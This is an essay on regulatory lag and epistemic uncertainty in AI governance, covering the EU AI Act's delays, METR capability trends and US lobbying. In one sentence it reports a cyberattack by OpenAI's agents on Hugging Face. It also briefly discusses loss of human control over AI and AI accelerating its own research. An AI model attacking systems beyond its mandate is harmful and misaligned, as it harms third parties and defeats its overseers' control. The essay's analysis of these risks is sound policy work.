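# Epistemic uncertainty and regulatory lag in the governance of advanced AI

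## Knowledge, uncertainty and delay in regulation

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so learning more can in principle reduce it. Regulatory lag is the time from a change in a technology or its effects until a rule addressing it takes effect. Both are old problems for governments, and they occur together in the regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, release new models within months of the last. Companies and government offices now use AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with tools and little human involvement. An agency that does not know what these systems do will tend to write its rules late, or on time but wrong. If the rules are late enough, what the agency learned may no longer describe the systems in use.

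### What a regulator has to find out

If a bank puts an AI agent in charge of customers' disputes over charges, a financial regulator can't do anything useful until it knows what the agent can do, including whether it can issue refunds on its own and whether a customer can talk it into one. The regulator also needs to know where the agent is in use, whether at one bank or at forty running the same model. Finally, it needs to know what harm the agent causes, such as wrongly refused refunds that most customers will never recognise as mistakes, and which measure would reduce that harm.

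Even an obvious safeguard, such as requiring a human to approve an AI agent's output, can fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the democracy movement. The company's investigation reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. The company already required human approval, the safeguard that a regulator would probably have ordered. Seven people took part in a four-stage process, but some of them signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it back for approval.

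In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), Andrew Askland argued that legislators, regulators and judges cannot apply a principle well to facts they misunderstand. Askland rejected the alternative of ignoring a technology until it nears the market. Officials who follow the research from the start have less to learn at the end, and a design can still change in the early years.

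The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, distinguishes gaps in scientific understanding from information asymmetries. Developers themselves often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, or predict from pre-release tests how it will behave in use. But they do know what data they trained it on, what safety problems came up and how it scored on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. A disclosure law can correct the asymmetry by requiring developers to share what they know, but it cannot fill gaps in their own understanding.

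### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that the word "epistemic" comes from the Greek for knowledge, and its usual counterpart, "aleatory", from the Latin for the rolling of dice. Aleatory uncertainty is chance. More data will improve an estimate of the odds but will not remove the variability itself, according to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026). A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. After ten thousand trials, a regulator might know the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point and still not know which customer will get a wrong answer. The regulator can, however, decide what error rate is tolerable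 and who pays for the failures.

Gathering information reduces epistemic uncertainty. If the developer of the bank's agent tested it but never published the results, the regulator is uncertain about something the developer already knows. A single legal demand for those results would resolve that uncertainty.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the observer. An engineer who recorded the random numbers behind the chatbot's answer could in principle reproduce it exactly, so for that engineer the Tuesday error was not due to chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the general point that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model of the situation.

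Deep uncertainty is harder to deal with. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces in a system relate, the probabilities of different outcomes, or how to value those outcomes. AI's effect on employment meets all three conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect wages and employment to fall. These economists disagree about which model of the economy to use, so they cannot agree on the probabilities. Even if they could, people would still have to decide how to weigh cheaper services against ruined careers.

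*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which concerns quantities inside the analyst's frame, from a deeper kind, which concerns the frame itself. Economists call the deeper kind Knightian uncertainty, and other writers call it ontological. The distinction matters in practice because an agency that mistakes deep uncertainty for an ordinary gap in its knowledge will commission a study and wait for it, even though the study will not settle the question. This is true even if deep uncertainty is only a severe form of epistemic uncertainty, as one could argue on the grounds that time will eventually answer some of these questions.

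### Why rules come late

The sociologist William F. Ogburn gave the best-known early account of lag in 1922. He argued that inventions change first and the laws and customs that depend on them adjust later, leaving a period of maladjustment known as "cultural lag". In his main example, industrial accidents, machinery changed factory work years before the law began to compensate injured workers routinely. The idea stayed popular into the 1950s, though critics attacked it as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*.

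That criticism applies to regulatory lag too. To call a rule late, one must first judge that it was needed. The American jurist Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that new technologies mostly do not need rules of their own, because general legal principles already cover them. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reasoning no longer holds for AI, because the systems are opaque, regulators know less than developers, and the same chatbot can be harmless in customer service and dangerous as a source of mental health advice. The paper cites Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, within months of its release in late 2022, as a case of technology developing faster than institutions can respond. But the ban also fits Easterbrook's argument, since Italy's regulator acted quickly under data protection law that was already in force.

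In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, added another reason why the delay is so hard to remove. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know of them and can change the technology, and these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. In 1908 it would have been easy to redesign the motor car, but nobody could foresee leaded petrol and urban smog. By the time such harms are plain, as Collingridge put it, "control has become costly and slow". The difficulty is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology in use gather around it and obstruct control.

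Many writers cite the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to despair of controlling technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that far more people cite Collingridge than read him carefully, and point out that he also proposed remedies. The main one was corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes can be discovered and undone quickly and cheaply, and keeping other options open. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without predicting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said could not be done. Croy's own answer is that some consequences are easier to predict than others. For example, the electric car of 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

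This seems to be true of AI as well. The bank's agent will probably fail in ways familiar to anyone who has dealt with a call centre. The effects of forty banks' agents negotiating with one another are harder to foresee, as the car's were in 1908. General-purpose AI may also pose both halves of the dilemma at once. A hospital or a bank can come to depend on a product by building its routines around it, while the developer replaces the underlying model with one that nobody outside the company has studied.

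In the 2011 collection, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, contrasted the exponential growth of computing power and biological data with evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts had been getting slower. The contributors called the resulting gap the pacing problem. The way lawmakers write statutes is part of the problem. The US Congress once tied legal deadlines to a particular ozone standard and made no provision for updates to it, though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating the standard. AI law has produced similar cases. Tekla Emborg noted in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act contained no definition of general-purpose AI, a gap that troubled negotiators until the last weeks of 2023. Other rules assign duties according to the computing power used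 to train a model. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models are run, which a training threshold does not count.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge described a similar dilemma, in which waiting makes the technology harder to change. In the evidence dilemma, the harm may occur during the wait, even if the technology remains easy to change. Economists have built decision models for weighing the error of acting too early against that of acting too late.

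### Epistemic control

Banking supervision works much of the time, even though no supervisor has complete knowledge of the banking system. A society needs to know enough to notice an error and correct it. Here, "epistemic control" means a society's ability to know what its AI-mediated systems are doing well enough to correct them. The phrase has no settled meaning in the literature. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, uses it for a mind's capacity to check claims against evidence and revise them, which, according to the paper, language models lack. An AI-mediated system is an arrangement of people, organisations and AI in which AI makes, shapes or carries out many of the decisions, such as the one formed by the bank, its agent and its customers.

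Official definitions of control mostly concern people's power over a machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Chin and colleagues find this too narrow. In their account, people are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so humanity can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. Control in this sense requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the sensing can fail because the readings are distorted, too coarse or too late.

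Epistemic control is narrower than control in Chin and colleagues' sense because it excludes how people choose their goals, but it covers more than the ability to switch a system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three requirements for human intervention: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. The paper also notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. The closest description of the failure at issue is the 2025 safety report's "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, without any AI having to resist them.

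Some social theorists doubt that anybody controls a society. Chin and colleagues discuss two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions is already an imperfect kind of control. Imperfect control is enough for correction, but the theorists' doubt does point to a real difficulty, since humanity has no central authority and no deliberately designed control loop. Epistemic control is therefore spread unevenly among different parties, and a developer may have a good deal of it over a product about which the regulator knows almost nothing.

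### A loop among four parties

The parties are AI systems, companies, states and people. Some scholars propose treating AI as a fourth societal actor, but the loop works the same way if AI is only a tool.

Suppose the bank's agent handles most disputes well but files complaints about a new kind of hidden fee under "general enquiries". Customers get used to the agent and stop writing letters. The regulator, short of staff, takes its complaint statistics from the agent's logs, which show many slow refunds and few problems with fees. It orders banks to pay refunds within five days. Banks then deploy agents tuned to spot refund cases, and these agents file even more of the other cases under "general enquiries". The next year's figures show refunds improving and no fee problem. The original error was small, but it lasted because the regulator relied on logs from agents that its own rule had changed.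 A few hundred raw transcripts, or a letter from one customer, might have exposed it.

Chin and colleagues describe part of this problem at a single firm, the payments company Klarna. It gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with a reported average of eleven for human agents. The speed figures looked excellent while service on unusual cases got worse. Klarna noticed, and its chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could observe its own customers and reverse its own decision, whereas a state has to detect such problems across thousands of firms, often using data those firms supply.

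The general worry is that AI makes the arrangements people live in more complex, regulators and citizens understand them less well, and correction then fails. Any of these claims could be wrong. Officials may keep up with the complexity by using AI to inspect AI, or by forcing developers to disclose more. Correction can also work without full understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and a drug regulator can withdraw a medicine because patients fall ill, without knowing why they do. And when officials understand a harm but still leave it alone, something other than missing knowledge must explain their inaction.

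## How long rules take and how fast AI changes

A new rule normally goes through five stages before it changes what anyone does. Officials notice a technology or its effects, enough people agree that there is a problem, a legislature passes a law, officials and standards bodies write the technical details, and an agency enforces the rule. Different things slow each stage, so speeding up only one stage may save little time.

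### The stages of delay

Governments are slow to notice a change that their statistics don't measure. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes a warehouse in which mobile robots take over moving goods while workers still pick, pack and check them. Nobody has lost a job, so the employment statistics stay the same, even though the work has changed and hours and wages may change too. Statistics on robots don't help much either. Manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure doesn't show which tasks the robots took over or how many run on general AI models.

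People can notice a technology long before they agree on what to do about it. By late 2023 every EU negotiator had heard of ChatGPT, but they were still arguing about general-purpose AI while industry lobbied to keep the models behind such chatbots out of the AI Act, as Emborg reported for Verfassungsblog.

Legislation is slow in the EU because three institutions have to agree on one text. The European Commission drafts it, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers each take a position, and then all three negotiate. Emborg discusses a faster route, the delegated act, which lets the Commission change the less essential parts of a law on its own unless Parliament or the Council objects. In May 2023 Parliament proposed letting the Commission add new areas to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission's draft had only let it amend the uses within areas already listed.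 Delegated acts save time, but elected representatives then approve fewer of the changes.

Even a finished law may be too vague to follow. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from a program that ranks job applicants. The company selling the program needs a technical standard to find out what to test and what score is good enough. Committees of experts write these standards by consensus, which often takes years. An agency with staff and legal powers then has to enforce the law. Under the AI Act, each member state has to set up its own authorities, and some products also need an approved outside body to check them.

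Liu divides the delay differently, into three lags. Observational lag is the time it takes for a technology's deployment and effects to become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a new enforceable duty or a formal competition review. Public statements and early consultations do not count. Distributive lag is the time until help reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

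Observational lag is much the same as slow noticing, but institutional lag covers everything from agreement to enforcement. That category is too broad for the AI Act, where the cause of the delay changed from year to year. Distributive lag is a useful addition because it can continue after a good rule is in place. A government might regulate warehouse robots well and still take years to retrain the workers they replaced. Liu also warns that the lags need not come in order, and that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while missing most of them.

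### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, on 30 November 2022, while the EU institutions were still working on the text. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. Bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025 and duties for developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026).

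The 2021 proposal centred on duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets access to essential services. Providers must manage risks, meet requirements on data quality and assess their systems before selling them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as toys, but neither date was kept.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing member states' delays in naming their authorities and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. The Commission itself contributed to the shortage by missing its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* (2026), which cites the news site Euractiv. When the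 Omnibus was finally published, the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards or other support tools were available, or on a final date if they were not. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026). According to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the law firm Garrigues, the Council approved the amendments on 29 June 2026, the Official Journal published them on 24 July, and they entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

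The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, gives much the same reasons for the delay as the Commission did. Standards were late, and so were member states in setting up their authorities and systems for checking products, which made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The preamble does not list AI outpacing the high-risk rules, or officials no longer understanding AI, among these reasons. The delay came from working out technical details and preparing for enforcement, after legislators had settled their main arguments.

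The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, 2026), and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). So the rules for a technology that the 2021 draft did not define began to apply more than two years before the high-risk rules, which were the draft's main subject. One likely reason is that a single office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models and developers could follow a code of practice, whereas the high-risk duties depend on 27 member states and on formal standards.

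The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the date listed in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. That was less than thirteen months after the Commission first proposed the Omnibus.

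### How far capabilities move while a rule is on its way

If a rule takes *L* months to arrive and some measure of AI capability doubles every *T* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) in the meantime. With a lag of twelve months and a doubling time of six months, the measure doubles twice and ends up four times as high.

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to attempt a set of tasks, and uses their successful attempts to estimate how long each task takes a human expert. Each AI model makes six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It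 measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run unattended, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a slower trend since 2019, with a doubling time of 196.5 days (about six and a half months). The table applies both rates to the AI Act.

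| Interval | Months | Growth if length doubles every 6.5 months | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release to the duties for general-purpose models | 32 | about 31 times | about 480 times |
| Proposal to the original high-risk date | 63 | about 900 times | about 200,000 times |
| Proposal to the postponed high-risk date | 79 | about 5,000 times | about 4.3 million times |
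| The postponement alone | 16 | about 5.6 times | about 22 times |

The slower rate is the better guide for the years up to 2025. Nobody observed a doubling time of 3.6 months in 2021, so the very large numbers in the last column do not describe what happened. The faster rate matters most for the postponement, much of which still lies ahead. Sixteen months of growth would take AI from tasks of one working week to tasks of between six weeks and five months.

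Small errors in the doubling time have large effects because it is in the exponent. If *T* were 10% longer than 3.6 months, growth during the postponement would be about 16-fold instead of 22-fold. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks can affect the doubling time more. According to a forum post, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its task collection in January 2026.

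The measure also becomes less useful as models improve, because a test that models nearly always pass can't be used to compare them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra reported that a model released soon afterwards already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for the new collection are estimates. A legislator setting a date for 2027 would have had trouble learning what models could do in 2026, and more trouble predicting what they could do a year later.

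Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings may therefore reflect little improvement in ability.

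Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the task lengths estimated from METR's data were 33 times those that models managed inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. METR has long said that its tasks are tidier than paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. For its November update, it tried some less tidy tasks, asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If Naam is right, *T* should be much longer than 3.6 months for most workplaces.

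METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, however accurate, is not a measure of risk. A nudification app does work that would take a skilled photo editor perhaps an hour, and it would do just as much harm if AI had never become able to handle longer tasks. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate against women whether the underlying model can handle tasks of ten minutes or a week, and the duty to test it for bias is as useful in 2027 as it would have been in 2021. Growth in task length matters more for rules that assume AI can't do certain things. A rule that lets a bank's AI agent work without supervision because it can only handle simple refunds will be out of date once the agent can renegotiate a loan.

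### Comparing lag across laws and countries

There is very little systematic measurement of regulatory lag. Liu proposes several indicators, including the share of deployments that companies report in a standard form and the delay between a verified warning and a formal review, but gives no values for them. Liu also cites China, which introduced a national system of standards for humanoid robots in 2026. The system shows that officials noticed the field early, but it doesn't require regular reports on where the robots work or what happens to the workers.

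Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT about four months after its release. The EU took 39 months to bring the AI Act from proposal to entry into force, then eight months to amend it. The same institutions can therefore work at very different speeds. These few dates can't be used to rank countries, though, because Italy applied an existing law to one company while the EU was writing a new one for all its member states.

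Estimates of regulatory lag depend on which start and end dates are used. For general-purpose models, the lag could be measured from April 2021, when the Commission left them out of its draft, or from November 2022, when ChatGPT made the omission obvious. It could end in August 2025, when the duties began, or a year later, when the AI Office's full enforcement role began. Depending on the dates chosen, the lag for this one set of rules is between 32 and 63 months. A study of enacted laws would also understate the typical lag, because it would leave out bills that have no end date, such as the AI bills stalled in the US Congress.

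### Whether slow adoption gives regulators time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that comparisons like the one in the table measure the wrong kind of change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption takes decades, because people have to change their habits and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. If AI affects society at the speed of adoption, a law that takes five years is not obviously late.

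They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Of about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime, most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why buyers are cautious. It looked accurate in the developer's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

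Their figures on ordinary use date from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). About a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). These figures suggest that, four years after ChatGPT, AI is changing the economy gradually, and that regulators of some industries have much less time than others.

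Part of the argument is also circular. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation is one of the things that slow adoption in risky fields, and they cite the US system for approving medical devices and the AI Act. Hospitals are cautious partly because the rules were in place before the products arrived. A regulator who waited because adoption is slow would be weakening one of the causes of that slowness.

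The argument is weakest for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A few thousand users of nudification apps can victimize a very large number of women and children who never used the apps themselves. The EU's legislators spoke of an "urgent need" for a ban without mentioning what share of the public used such apps. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of successful regulation raises a similar problem. A small number of specialist firms carry out automated high-frequency trading, yet it is thought to have played a part in the "flash crash" of 2010. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but only after the crash.

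AI companies also don't need outside customers to use their own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so faster research is not directly relevant. This is the main point of disagreement. If they are right, a regulator can use adoption figures to estimate how much time is left. Those figures won't help if a model can do serious damage inside the company that built it, or in the hands of its first hundred users.

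### Gaps that existing law can fill

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects to describing law and technology as being in a race. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) argued that most technical change causes no legal problems, and that when problems do arise, the phrase "the law is lagging" lumps several kinds together. Sometimes new conduct needs a new rule. In other cases it is unclear how an existing rule applies, or the rule covers too much or too little, or it has lost its purpose. A court or an agency can often clear up an uncertainty without legislation, so counting the months until a new statute makes little sense.

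The AI Act contains more than one of these problems. The 2021 draft covered too little because it dealt with systems built for a specific purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. Existing law could not easily have filled that gap, so "lag" seems a fair word here. The nudification ban is less clear-cut. Lawmakers acknowledged in the preamble that the same conduct may already break other laws, including criminal law, and they gave clarity for companies as one of their aims. But they also prohibited companies from selling a system that foreseeably produces such images unless they have taken reasonable steps to prevent them, even if they never meant the system for that purpose. A criminal law aimed at the person who makes an image might not reach the company that supplied the tool.

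Where existing law already covers a harm, Bennett Moses's argument implies that one should measure how long the harm takes to discover. When a bank's AI agent wrongly refuses a refund, for example, the customer's right to the money usually comes from consumer law that is older than the agent, so no legislature has to act. But someone still has to discover the wrongful refusals, which may take years if the only records are the agent's own.

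## Whether ignorance or politics explains slow regulation

Governments may also be slow to regulate AI because they do not want to. On this view, officials often know enough to act but fear falling behind other countries, give way to pressure from companies, or distrust regulation in general. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A government that lacks knowledge can hire engineers and order companies to disclose more, but neither step will change much if officials have already decided against a rule.

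For its investigation *As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind*, published on 27 September 2026, The New York Times asked more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts why regulation is slow. According to the summary in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), the investigation found that four things hold governments back: domestic politics, officials' weak grasp of the technology, disputes between countries and fear of losing a race. Only the second is ignorance, but interviews can't show how much each factor counts, and politicians may find it easier to blame the speed of the technology than to admit they don't want a rule.

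### The White House and the states

President Trump has said that regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China, and has called AI safety risks a "hoax", according to Parekh. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states continued to pass them. California had already passed a law on frontier developers that September, New York's governor signed one, the RAISE Act, later in December, and Illinois followed in 2026. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart note that states often move before the federal government on new policy problems.

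The administration has sometimes intervened. In June 2026, as Ramzanali and Lenhart describe, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. So the administration was able to act and thought it knew enough to do so, but it opposed a general rule that would bind companies, and itself, in later cases.

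### The Trahan-Obernolte bill

In April 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models. According to the Times, they drafted it the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft combined twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call reported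 in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu proposed a separate "kill switch" bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu was responding to a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but could not interest enough colleagues.

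On 16 September ten representatives from both parties, including Trahan, Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to House leaders. They pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and asked for urgent action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quoted Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, calling an AI bill "impossible" before the November midterm elections. By the end of the month the Trahan-Obernolte bill was "on ice", in Parekh's words, and the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

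The objections to the June draft concerned how strict the rules should be and whether they should displace state law. More knowledge of AI would not have settled either dispute. The members who understood the bill had been asking for a vote, but ignorance may still have contributed to the delay, since leaders who do not understand a bill have one more reason not to schedule it.

### Lobbying and election money

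OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of a Financial Times report by the Norwegian news site digi.no. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

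OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together spent about $17 million on lobbying in six months, though some of that went on issues other than AI. This is a small sum for such companies, but large compared with what the government spends on understanding their products. The federal AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, and companies can refuse its tests, according to Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

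Far more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

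Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. After that the networks became cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed election filings and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost.

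The spending is good evidence of what the donors wanted, but it does little to show that they got it. More money supported Bores than opposed him, and the candidate who beat him was not a critic of regulation. Congress had also passed no safety rules for frontier models before Leading the Future was founded in August 2025. The money may still have had an effect that is hard to observe, because a legislator who saw $8.1 million spent on defeating the co-author of an AI law might decide not to write one.

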